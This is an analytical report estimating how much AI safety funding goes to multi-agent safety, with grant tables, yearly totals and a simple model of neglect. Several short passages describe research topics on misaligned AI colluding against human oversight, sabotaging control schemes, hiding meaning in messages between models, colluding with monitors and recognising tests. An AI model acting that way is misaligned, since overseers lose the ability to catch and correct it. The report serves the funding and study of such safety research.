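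In July 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) published five more grants, none of them on the first list. They add $364,681, £74,344 and 1,012,830 Swedish kronor. One funds a Stockholm peace research institute to study how interactions between AI agents might threaten international security. The foundation had made four other grants in 2025 that it had not yet published.

The first 12 grants are worth about $3.1 million and all 17 about $3.7 million, at $1.27 to the pound, $1.10 to the euro and ten kronor to the dollar. All conversions below use these rates, which are close to those in the foundation's accounts for 2023 and 2024.

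Not all of these grants are for multi-agent safety. Procaccia's policy aggregation project is multi-principal, and a $213,707 grant funds AI tools to help human negotiators in humanitarian crises. Leaving out these two would lower the total by 12 percent.

### Four figures for one year

The foundation's published figures for 2024 range from £657,000 to £1.73 million, depending on what they include.

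| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| £657,000 | New research grants |
| £750,096 | All grants to institutions |
| £1,028,238 | All grants, including PhD fellowships |
| £1,731,887 | All spending |

All four figures appear in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). The first is also the figure that *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) gives for new grants. The second appears in rounded form in the Charity Commission's *Financial history*, the regulator's public record of the foundation's finances. That record doesn't show £278,142 in PhD fellowships because it has no line for grants to individuals.

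The foundation's spending beyond grants included £381,545 on staff and £249,931 on events. That year it ran a summer school for 46 people, a retreat for 38 senior researchers, and a contest in which 197 participants built cooperative language-model agents. Most of this spending supports research on interacting agents, so it belongs in a count of resources but not of research grants.

The foundation had money to spend in 2024. It had expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research, depending on the quality of the proposals. It received more than 350 applications, funded three, and ended the year with £3.96 million in cash.

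### When a grant counts

The Cooperative AI Foundation records the full value of a grant in the year it makes the offer, unless the recipient has yet to meet the grant's conditions. A three-year award can therefore appear in a single year's accounts. The foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) shows £1,811,577 in grants, so the 2024 figure of £1,028,238 looks like a fall of 43 percent.

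But the 2023 accounts include the Stanford grant and two Harvard grants, which the published list dates from 2024. Spreading each of the 17 grants evenly over its listed years gives a total that rises from $0.5 million in 2023 to $1.3 million in 2024. These figures are a better guide to when researchers had the money than the accounts, which show when the foundation decided on the grants.

The lists also differ from the accounts. The list dates the FOCAL grant from 2021, but the 2023 accounts include £308,855 for Carnegie Mellon. They also include £194,277 for Cornell University, which, at the exchange rate implied by the Stanford grant, is almost exactly twice the $123,682 on the list. The list may show only half of the award, or one of the documents may contain a mistake.

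Exchange rates affect the totals too. The foundation keeps its accounts in pounds but makes most of its grants in dollars. It recorded a currency loss of £75,637 in 2023 and a gain of £38,918 in 2024, and included both in its spending. Its total spending fell by 26 percent between the two years, but would have fallen by 22 percent without these entries.

### The founding commitment and Macroscopic

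The Cooperative AI Foundation began with a $15 million commitment, announced in May 2021, from a Swiss nonprofit then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The nonprofit was later renamed Polaris Ventures and is now Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation's job advertisement *Chief Executive Officer* (2026) lists the same amount under the nonprofit's current name.

The accounts describe a smaller commitment spread over four years, listed as £8.95 million from Polaris in the 2023 report and $11.4 million from Macroscopic in the 2024 report. These are the same sum in different currencies, from one funder under two names. Neither report states whether this commitment is part of the original $15 million. If it is, adding all three figures would count most of the money three times.

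A pledge is also a poor guide to spending in the first few years. The table compares the original commitment with the audited figures for July 2022 to December 2024.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Commitment announced in 2021 | $15.0 million |
| Grant income recorded by the foundation | $8.6 million |
| Total spending | $5.3 million |
| Grants awarded | $3.6 million |

Macroscopic could be a much larger source of money for multi-agent safety than the foundation it supports. It gave about $30 million in 2025, according to the entry *Macroscopic Ventures* on the EA Forum, a discussion site about effective philanthropy. It planned to give up to $100 million in 2026. Cooperation between advanced AI systems is one of its three AI safety priorities, along with preventing misuse and the welfare of AI systems.

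Macroscopic has not published how it divides its money among its three priorities. An equal split would put $33 million into cooperation in 2026, but there is no evidence of one. Macroscopic also supports other causes, such as animal welfare, and AI work outside the three priorities. For example, it is collaborating on a call for proposals of around $10 million on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe (Astralis Foundation, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, 2026). Without further information, the numerator can include only the money Macroscopic gives to named multi-agent work.

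### Money that passes through several organisations

Regranting can inflate a total, as in the case of FOCAL. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, the lab was to receive $500,000 from the foundation and $3 million directly from the foundation's own funder, now Macroscopic. Adding both grants to the $15 million commitment gives $18.5 million, but at most $18 million of this is separate money, because the $500,000 came out of the foundation's funds. Counting the grants again as the lab's $3.5 million in income would bring the total to $22 million.

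Counting money where someone finally spends it is safer. The $500,000 then counts once, as research at FOCAL, and what the foundation spends on its own staff and events counts as the foundation's spending. The transfer from Macroscopic to the foundation doesn't count.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict involving powerful AI systems, gets money from several of the same sources. Macroscopic has funded it in the past, and the Cooperative AI Foundation gave it £74,344 to study how AI models might acquire goals such as spite. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the center reports that a grant from the Foresight Institute, another nonprofit funder, also supported this research.

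The center hoped to raise $400,000 toward its 2026 budget, but that target is not a measure of what it received or spent. Much of its recent work would also fall outside a narrow definition of multi-agent safety. In 2025, for example, its researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which training one model to behave badly in a narrow area makes it behave badly in others.

The Foresight Institute has a funding programme for safety in multi-agent settings, but its description of the programme gives no amounts. One past project tests whether AI agents can collude through hidden messages. Another studies how a single agent behaves when its own machinery is part of the environment it acts on, so even a programme for multi-agent safety includes some work that a strict count would exclude. The Cooperative AI Foundation is a past recipient, which is another way the same money could be counted twice.

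### The June 2026 call

The joint call for proposals that opened on 11 June 2026 offers up to $10 million, about 2.7 times the value of the 17 published grants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) lists the partners. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funds scientific research, manages the call. The other partners are the foundation, Google DeepMind, Google.org (Google's charitable arm) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding agency.

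The call is for research on large populations of AI agents that different people or organisations deploy, which is roughly the multi/multi case in Critch and Krueger's scheme. Google DeepMind lists four priorities:

- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
- the science of agent networks, including how they fail and how new abilities emerge in groups
- secure systems for agents to establish identity, reputation and commitments
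- methods for monitoring and controlling agents after deployment.

Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 in the first tier, for exploratory studies and pilots, or $300,000 to $1 million in the second, for larger projects. Projects last one to two years. The full budget would pay for ten projects at $1 million each or 33 at $300,000.

Universities and other nonprofits anywhere in the world could lead a project, and companies could join as partners. Proposals had to show that commercial interests were unlikely to solve the problem, because the Cooperative AI Foundation expected market forces to solve some multi-agent problems and wanted to fund work on the rest. The call excluded research aimed at promoting a specific policy or law.

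The announced awards may overstate what researchers receive, even after the winners are known. Schmidt Sciences usually pays for a multi-year project through a series of one-year gifts, and later gifts depend partly on progress, so a two-year award of $1 million could begin as a payment of $500,000. The announcements also don't show how much each partner is contributing. If the foundation's part comes from its Macroscopic money, or ARIA's from its own programme on agents, adding the call to those budgets would count some money twice.

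Applications closed on 8 August, and the partners expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Blog* had no announcement by late October.

### ARIA's programme on trust between agents

ARIA also runs Scaling Trust, a programme with a budget of nearly £50 million (about $63 million). It funds tools and research that would let AI agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. The programme centres on the Arena, a physical space in Britain where agents will run small businesses that trade and make payments. ARIA plans to use a prize pool of several million pounds to reward some teams for running successful businesses and others for finding weaknesses in them.

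The first small projects ran from December 2025 to February 2026, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*. The main call followed, with a deadline in March. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects of three to 18 months, with possible renewal.

By October 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed seven projects on tools and described two teams working on theory. ARIA does not give amounts for individual projects, but under the call's limits on grant size, nine grants would total between £0.9 million and £27 million. ARIA plans to award further grants every quarter.

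It is debatable how much of this money is for multi-agent safety. One project automates the design of rules for interactions between agents, and another looks for security flaws in such rules. Both concern interacting systems, but a coder would have to decide whether secure coordination is a safety purpose. Other projects fit less well. One provides manufacturing data, and a theory team's work on models that produce a checkable proof with each answer may involve only one AI system. A coder therefore shouldn't add the programme's full budget to the numerator without checking the individual projects.

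### Yearly totals, 2021 to 2026

The low figures in the table below include only the 17 published grants, each spread evenly over the calendar years given in the lists. The high figures for 2021 to 2024 also include the foundation's other grants and running costs, where accounts are available. They also include the $3 million that FOCAL was to receive directly from Macroscopic, spread over 2021 to 2025 like the foundation's grant to the lab.

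The high figures for 2025 and 2026 include an assumed $3 million a year in total spending by the foundation, the size of its 2024 instalment from Macroscopic. The high figure for 2026 also includes half of the joint call's $10 million and half of the £27 million maximum for ARIA's nine grants, since projects that start in 2026 may continue into 2027.

| Year | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) | Largest addition in the high figure |
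|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Macroscopic's direct support for FOCAL |
| 2022 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Macroscopic's direct support for FOCAL |
| 2023 | 0.5 | 1.8 | The foundation's staff, events and other costs |
| 2024 | 1.3 | 3.2 | The foundation's fellowships, staff and events |
| 2025 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Assumed spending by the foundation |
| 2026 | 0.3 | 25.1 | ARIA's grants at their maximum size |

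The low figure for 2026 includes only what remains of older grants, because the second list ends in July 2025, so its fall doesn't mean that funding fell. The high figures leave out Foresight's programme and any other grants for cooperation that Macroscopic made, so they aren't strict upper limits.

Most of the 2026 range comes from ARIA. Its nine grants add $17.1 million to the high figure, but would add only about $0.6 million if each were the minimum size. Without ARIA, the high figure for 2026 would be $8 million, still more than twice the figure for 2025.

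## Finding multi-agent work in general safety funders' grants

Most AI safety money comes from general funders, which support many kinds of safety work. If dedicated multi-agent funders give *d*, general funders give *G*, and a proportion *p* of the general money goes to multi-agent safety, then

share = (*d* + *pG*) / (*d* + *G*).

General funders gave more than $500 million in 2025. One percent of that is over $5 million, which is more than the high estimate of $3.6 million for dedicated multi-agent funding that year. The funding share therefore depends mainly on *p*, the fraction of general funders' money that goes to multi-agent work, and estimating *p* requires sorting their grants.

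A coder can sort grants by the research areas in the funder's call for proposals, by the grants' titles and summaries, or by each recipient's usual work. Calls are easy to read, but a funder may pay for different work from what it asked for. Titles and summaries describe the research more directly, although a short one can leave out a second subject. When a grant supports a whole organisation, the recipient's usual work may be the only evidence of what the grant funded.

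### Research areas in calls for proposals

*A Call for AI Safety Research*, published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in early 2025, offered about $40 million for technical safety research and listed 21 research areas. None of their headings is about multi-agent or multi-principal problems, but two of the areas involve several models.

The first area is control evaluations, which test whether a supervision scheme still works if some of the AI systems in it try to sabotage it. A red team directs the untrustworthy systems, and a blue team tries to get useful work out of them or catch them. Open Philanthropy wanted to know, among other things, whether misaligned systems could collude against human oversight. The second area includes communication between models. When one copy of a language model sends another a question, the message might carry a meaning that people can't see in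 the words.

Both were among eight areas that Open Philanthropy was especially eager to fund. Projects on collusion would pass Hammond and colleagues' test. But the danger in both areas is that AI systems escape their developer's control, and neither description mentions systems that serve different owners.

Open Philanthropy ruled out multi-model work in a third area, new ways to stop models breaking their developers' rules. Its *TAIS RFP*, a guide to the 21 areas, required these projects to improve the worst behaviour of a single model rather than add other models to monitor it, because the monitors would have defects of their own.

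If the money had been split equally among the 21 areas, two areas would have received 9.5 percent, or $3.8 million. This is a poor estimate of spending because Open Philanthropy set no budget for each area, expected to fund some work outside the list, and planned grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It also acknowledged that the list favoured topics its evaluators knew well, so the lack of a multi-agent heading may reflect their backgrounds more than a judgement about importance.

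The UK AI Security Institute devoted more space to multi-agent problems in its call for the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. One of the four topics in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a part of the project's research agenda, covers collusion, commitment and agents that can read each other's code. The institute asked how to stop AI agents colluding with the system that monitors them, and what it should mean to call two models "independent". It said these questions matter because some alignment proposals rely on AI models checking one another.

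### Titles and summaries

Sorting grants by call topic can miss a lot of multi-agent work, as the AI Safety Fund shows. AI companies and charities set up the fund in 2023 with more than $10 million. In 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 projects that had together received over $5 million. These grants came from calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agent evaluation, and synthetic content. A coder who looked only at those topics would probably record no multi-agent work.

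Two of the 11 titles (18 percent) are clearly multi-agent. A University of Toronto project studies how sanctioning, or punishing those who break rules, can emerge and help regulate systems of several language-model agents. The Institute for Decentralized AI is working on oversight of multi-agent networks. The forum did not publish the size of each grant, but at the average of about $450,000, the two projects would have received $0.9 million in total.

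The UK AI Security Institute's Systemic Safety Grants have a similar proportion. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 projects with grants of up to £200,000 each. Three titles concern interacting AI systems:

- a University of Edinburgh project on AI agents in competitive and cooperative games
- a University of Leeds project on cooperation among AI agents in telecommunications
- a King's College London project on the cooperative behaviour of generative agents.

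A keyword search for "agents" would find five titles, but two of them are about agents that use a computer's operating system and agents that check information, and neither title suggests that the agents interact. Sorting by the institute's own themes gives another result. The theme on how agents interact describes work on games, but the institute seems to place the telecommunications project under securing infrastructure.

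Of the 31 projects in the two programmes, five (16 percent) have multi-agent titles, compared with 1.9 percent of conference papers. But the programmes are small, worth at most about $10 million in total, and one specifically aimed to protect society from risks that spread through shared systems. They show that general funders do support multi-agent safety, but not how often the larger ones do.

The Alignment Project is larger. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded more than £27 million in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The first cohort had 60 projects, and seven of them give some idea of the range. UK AISI describes Scientist AI and the mechanism design project, both discussed earlier as border cases, and a Stanford project to make the results of AI training more predictable. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E Faculty Among AI Alignment Project Awardees* describes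 two more, one that models how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system and one that studies what data an agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. The sixth, described in TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), is about designing interactions between people and AI. The seventh is about models that can tell when someone is testing them.

None of the seven summaries or titles describes a risk from interactions among AI systems. However, the summary of the mechanism design project leaves out its multi-agent work, and other summaries may do the same. Seven projects are also too few to represent 60. If six of the 60 were multi-agent, a random sample of seven would include none of them almost half the time. These seven are not a random sample, because the institute and the recipients chose which projects to publicise.

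### Grants to whole organisations

The project on models that recognise tests also shows how sorting grants by recipient can misclassify them. One of its leaders runs a research group called Cooperative Machine Intelligence for People-Aligned Safe Systems, which works partly on cooperative multi-agent systems (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026). A coder who went by the group's name would count the grant as multi-agent, but it pays for ways to counteract a model's awareness of tests, which is a single-agent problem.

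Unrestricted support creates the opposite error. In 2025 FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, secured commitments of more than $30 million for research and building up the field, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). If 5 percent of that money paid for multi-agent work, that would be $1.5 million, more than the Cooperative AI Foundation's published grants for the year. A coder who gave the organisation a single label would record either zero or $30 million as multi-agent funding.

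A better method is to calculate a minimum and a maximum. The minimum counts only grants to organisations that work mainly on the topic, and the maximum also counts the full grants to organisations that do some work on it. For AI as a whole, this method gives a range of $28.2 million to $30.6 million out of SFF's roughly $34 million in recommendations for 2025. The range is narrow because it is clear whether most of the recipients work on AI.

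The range for multi-agent safety would be much wider. Suppose ten organisations receive $1 million each. One works only on multi-agent safety, and four others spend 5 percent of their time on it. Counting only the first organisation gives a minimum of 10 percent of the money, and counting all five in full gives a maximum of 50 percent. The true figure is 12 percent, but to find it the coder would have to ask the four organisations how they use their staff.

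SFF's own categories don't separate out multi-agent work. In 2026, it divided its main round into tracks and recommended $31.2 million under "Freedom" and $8.0 million under "Fairness". Each track funded many organisations, so a coder would still have to examine them one by one, even under "Fairness", whose name might suggest a multi-principal concern.

Coefficient Giving matters most because of its size. Its fund for AI lists 189 grants for 2025, worth $324.3 million. The average grant, $1.7 million, is larger than the Cooperative AI Foundation's published total for the year. Some much larger grants can't be assigned to any research topic. For example, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years in general support. BlueDot trains people for careers in AI safety, and its graduates may go on to study anything from interpretability to collusion.

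Manifund, a platform for funding public projects, runs Trace, a database of more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders. Trace could help a coder find candidate grants, but Manifund warns that most of its cause labels were assigned by AI and may be wrong. Trace also fills gaps with estimates. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, only 9 percent of the estimated money appears as individual grants, and the rest has no grant titles to classify.

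### Total AI safety funding

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, has the best recent figures for the denominator. Its 2025 column gives money donated, partly estimated, and its 2026 column gives expected totals.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
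| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| **Sum** | **566** | **1,852** |

The 2026 sum is more than three times the 2025 sum, but much of it is uncertain. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, not AI alone. Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum for all its causes. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate based on more than $130 million in grants that the foundation was finalising in June. By November it had not published a list of those grants.

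Published grants and recommendations for 2026 came to about $367 million by then, a fifth of the expected total. That figure excludes some of the largest grants. Coefficient's public database omits a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies AI control.

Even the figures for 2025 keep changing. Coefficient's AI fund listed 184 grants for that year in July 2026 and 189 by November, as it added back-dated ones. The 2025 total for Coefficient's Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks. Anyone who repeats the calculation should record the download date.

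Some money also appears in more than one row. Coefficient funds part of BlueDot's grantmaking, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main funder with his wife Cari Tuna, also contributes $29 million to SFF's 2026 round and some of the money for Lightcone Commons, a new joint grant process. Manifund doesn't expect these overlaps to change the overall picture much.

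Funding from government programmes can also be counted twice. The Alignment Project is not in the table, but two of its backers, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, are. Other backers may announce their contributions separately. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects have joined the Alignment Project, each with up to $165,000 a year. Adding CIFAR's $1 million to the Alignment Project's £27 million could therefore double-count those grants.

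Manifund has much less information on 2021 to 2024. SFF organised $33 million in gifts and grants in 2023 and $41 million in 2024, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $5 million to $6 million a year. Their combined total for 2023 and 2024 was roughly $85 million, which excludes Coefficient's funding. A four-year total of $300 million for all funders would therefore be low, and $1 billion would mean an average of $250 million a year, a little under half the 2025 level. Both four-year totals are assumptions, chosen to give a wide range.

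### The funding share

No published study appears to measure what share of AI safety funding goes to multi-agent work. The percentages below are new estimates calculated from the funders' and Manifund's figures, and neither Manifund nor any funder has endorsed them. The low cases combine a small numerator with a large denominator, and the high cases do the reverse.

| Period | Case | Multi-agent ($ million) | All AI safety ($ million) | Share (percent) |
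|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2024 | Low | 2.2 | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| 2021–2024 | High | 6.7 | 300 | 2.2 |
| 2025 | Low | 1.2 | 576 | 0.2 |
| 2025 | High | 11.7 | 491 | 2.4 |
| 2026 | Low | 0.9 | 1,887 | 0.05 |
| 2026 | High | 55.4 | 1,235 | 4.5 |

For 2021 to 2024, the numerators are the sums of the low and high yearly totals for dedicated funders in the previous section. They include nothing from general funders.

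For 2025, the low numerator is the Cooperative AI Foundation's published grants. The high numerator includes $10 million, on the assumption that Macroscopic spent a third of its $30 million on cooperation between AI systems. This replaces the earlier high estimate for dedicated funders, because the money in that estimate also came from Macroscopic. The high numerator also includes $1.7 million for the five multi-agent projects found by title, with the three British grants counted at their maximum and the two AI Safety Fund grants at the average.

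Both 2025 denominators include $10 million for the British systemic safety grants and the AI Safety Fund, which are not in Manifund's sum. The high case excludes Coefficient's $85 million Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund because some of that money may go to risks other than AI.

The low numerator for 2026 is $0.3 million from older Cooperative AI Foundation grants plus $0.6 million for the smallest grants ARIA's programme allows. The high numerator includes a third of Macroscopic's $100 million, $17.1 million for ARIA's grants at their maximum, and half of the $10 million joint call. The low numerator leaves out the joint call because Manifund found no announced winners by 1 November.

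The low-case denominator for 2026 is Manifund's sum plus the Alignment Project's £27 million and ARIA's minimum. The high case reduces Coefficient's $1 billion to $481 million, the published total for its AI fund plus three large grants missing from the database. It also reduces the OpenAI Foundation's figure to $130 million and adds the money from ARIA and the joint call.

The ranges overlap too much to show whether the share rose or fell. The increase in dollars is clearer. The joint call alone is larger than the high estimate for dedicated funding over all of 2021 to 2024, although its winners will receive the money over one to two years.

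### How Macroscopic's choices change the 2026 figure

The largest item in the high numerator for 2026 comes from assuming that Macroscopic spends a third of its money on cooperation. Only that assumption varies in the table.

| Macroscopic money for cooperation in 2026 | Low case (percent) | High case (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Only what it provides through the Cooperative AI Foundation | 0.05 | 2.0 |
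| 10 percent of $100 million | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| One third of $100 million | 1.8 | 4.5 |

In the low case, moving from 10 percent to one third triples the share. For example, the calculation at 10 percent is

(10 + 0.6) / 1,887 = 0.6 percent,

where 0.6 in the numerator is ARIA's minimum in millions of dollars. The Cooperative AI Foundation's money doesn't appear separately because it is already part of Macroscopic's $10 million.

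One third is probably too high, because the $100 million isn't only for AI safety, and Manifund found that Macroscopic's staff page lists only one AI programme, AI governance. But there is no direct evidence for 10 percent either. A list of Macroscopic's 2026 grants, with amounts and purposes, would narrow the range more than a better count of the Cooperative AI Foundation's spending.

### Multi-agent work hidden in general grants

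The true share could exceed the high cases, because they include very little money from general funders. If these funders spent 1.9 percent of their remaining money on multi-agent safety, the same proportion as in the three-conference paper count, the 2025 share would rise from 0.2 to 2.1 percent in the low case and from 2.4 to 4.2 percent in the high case.

This calculation uses the paper count's result, so it doesn't confirm the count. It shows that a modest amount of hidden multi-agent work could outweigh all the known grants in the low case. The true proportion could also be below 1.9 percent, because general funders spend heavily on training, policy and security as well as research. Excluding that other spending would make the denominator smaller, so the share of research funding alone could be noticeably higher.

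None of these figures include safety spending inside AI companies. Grant databases show only what companies give to outsiders, such as the £5.6 million that OpenAI contributed to the Alignment Project. If companies had spent another $491 million on safety in 2025, the high-case share for that year would change from 2.4 percent to 1.2 percent if none of that money went to multi-agent work, or to 3.7 percent if 5 percent of it did.

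## Whether a small share shows neglect

People who call multi-agent safety neglected may be making any of three claims:

- AI safety funders and researchers spend little on it.
- They spend less on it than the problem merits.
- An extra dollar would do more good there than elsewhere in AI safety.

The counts support the first claim. Multi-agent work makes up 1.9 percent of safety papers at three large conferences and an estimated 0.2 to 2.4 percent of safety funding in 2025. The other two claims need different evidence. For example, a hospital that spends 2 percent of its budget on eye disease may be spending too little or too much, depending on how many patients have eye disease and how well treatment works. Even if it should spend more, the next dollar might do more good in another department if the hospital can't find an eye surgeon to hire.

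Charitable funders usually care most about how much good the next dollar would do. Open Philanthropy has described an approach to global health grants that aims for the same return on the last dollar spent on each cause. It also compares causes by importance, tractability (how much progress a given effort brings) and neglectedness. *Evaluation Frameworks*, an essay on choosing causes, treats these three qualities as a proxy for the good that extra effort would do.

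### The best share in a simple model

Suppose funders divide a fixed budget between multi-agent safety and the rest of AI safety, and the value of each field grows with the logarithm of its funding. Each doubling of a field's funding then adds the same value, so going from $1 million to $2 million does as much good as going from $10 million to $20 million.

Let *f* be the fraction of the budget that goes to multi-agent safety, and let *w* be the field's weight, meaning its importance times its tractability. The weights are scaled to add up to 1, so the rest of AI safety has a weight of 1 − *w*. Apart from a constant,

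total value = *w* ln(*f*) + (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *f*).

The value of an extra dollar is proportional to *w* / *f* in multi-agent safety and to (1 − *w*) / (1 − *f*) elsewhere. Moving money between the fields increases the total until these two values are equal, which happens when *f* = *w*. The best share is therefore the same as the field's weight. At any other share, an extra dollar for multi-agent safety is worth

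(*w* / *f*) / ((1 − *w*) / (1 − *f*))

times as much as an extra dollar elsewhere. With a share of 2 percent and a weight of 2 percent, the result is 1, so there is no neglect. If the weight is 10 percent, the result is

(0.10 / 0.02) / (0.90 / 0.98) ≈ 5.4.

The table gives the result for other weights and for three shares. These shares are close to the low estimate for 2025 funding, the share of conference papers and the highest existing count.

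| Weight | Share of 0.2 percent | Share of 2 percent | Share of 8 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 percent | 10.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 percent | 26.3 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 percent | 55.4 | 5.4 | 1.3 |

At a share of 2 percent, an extra dollar could be worth half as much as elsewhere or five times as much, and a more accurate count wouldn't show which. The model is also based on the share of funding, and the share of papers can replace it only if papers cost about the same to produce in both fields.

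The logarithm has some theoretical support. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt considers a research field with many separate problems. Some are thousands of times harder than others, and their benefits are unrelated to their difficulty. Researchers who start with the easiest problems might solve a group that cost about $1 million each, then a similar number that cost about $10 million each. The second group yields roughly the same benefit for ten times the money. Cotton-Barratt finds roughly the same pattern if researchers choose the best-value problems first or work on all of them at once.

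### Where the model fails

Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithm may be a poor approximation at the beginning or end of a field, and multi-agent safety is close to its beginning. The formula makes the first dollar in any field infinitely valuable, so a field with almost no money looks neglected however little it matters. The figure of 55 in the table therefore shouldn't be taken literally.

Some research also needs a minimum amount of money. If a realistic test environment for AI agents costs $5 million and is useless until it is finished, the first million achieves nothing unless other funders provide the rest. Multi-agent safety could then merit much more money even though one small donation would do more good elsewhere. In the logarithmic model, by contrast, an extra dollar always does more good in a field that gets less than it merits.

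A shortage of good projects has a similar effect. The Cooperative AI Foundation had money left over in 2024, so a larger donation that year might not have led to more research, at least not immediately.

Returns may also diminish more slowly than the logarithm implies. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a forum post on this question, describes a family of curves in which the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to resources raised to a power η. The logarithm is the case where η is 1. According to the post, Open Philanthropy used the logarithm by default but set η at 0.375 for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. If the best share for multi-agent safety is still 10 percent, this lower exponent reduces the advantage of an extra dollar from 5.4 to

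5.4^0.375 ≈ 1.9.

However, a field's best share of funding equals its weight only when returns are logarithmic. With weights of 10 and 90 percent and an exponent of 0.375, returns diminish more slowly, so it is best to put nearly all the money into the field with the larger weight. The other field's best share would be 0.3 percent, so a share of 2 percent would be too high.

Finally, low spending may reflect other funders' judgement. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, another forum post, argues that neglect is weak evidence of a good opportunity if other funders are well informed and share one's values, because they would probably have funded the best projects already. This objection is weaker if funders favour topics they already know, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 2025 list of research areas did so.

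### Critch's neglect scores

In a 2020 post, Critch scored ten research areas for neglect as well as usefulness. Critch defined neglect as how much technical progress an area had made relative to how much it needed, regardless of how much attention it was getting. Neglect in this sense is close to a field getting less than it merits, although it is measured by progress instead of money. The table shows the neglect scores for six of the areas, where 10 is the most neglected.

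| Research area | Simplest setting | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Several AI systems, no people | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Computational social choice | Several people, one AI system | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Several people, several AI systems | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | One person, one AI system | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Preference learning | One person, one AI system | 5 | 1 | 0 |
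| Agent foundations | One AI system, no people | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Accountability research aims to make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for the effects of machine learning. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents are and how they make decisions. The most neglected area on the list therefore concerned single agents. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) scored slightly below the ten areas' 2020 average of 4.6 for neglect.

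Critch expected MARL to keep growing because it is useful for training capable systems, but he did not expect the field to become more "civic-minded" unless arguments like those in the post changed researchers' thinking. The forecast of zero therefore applies only to the technique, and research on preventing conflict or collusion could remain scarce even if the forecast came true. The score of 7 for accountability is better evidence of neglect in settings with several people and several AI systems, though much accountability research concerns the conduct of companies.

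Later counts fit part of the forecast. Interpretability has become the largest safety topic at the three conferences, and alignment training, which overlaps with preference learning, is second. The counts can't test the MARL forecast because they don't classify most MARL research as safety. A large number of papers also doesn't prove that an area has made enough progress. Critch wrote the post with "essentially zero deference" to other researchers.

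### Fifty-three experts on 105 research areas

A survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that published Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers, drew on more people. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. They chose from 20 broad categories according to their expertise, then rated the areas within those categories from 1 to 5.

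One question was whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The other was whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues called the answers importance and tractability, and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They left out 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76.

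| Multi-agent research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics and evaluations | 7 | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 |
| Security | 8 | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 |
| Safety and emergent abilities | 11 | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 |
| Transparency and communication | 16 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| Collusion and collective behaviour | 17 | 4.43 | 3.80 | 16.83 |
| Network effects and instability | 18 | 4.33 | 3.83 | 16.61 |

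All six multi-agent areas ranked in the top quarter. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that funders pay for multi-agent test environments within two years. IAPS also included multi-agent systems among the four research goals it proposed for the US government's 2025 AI research plan.

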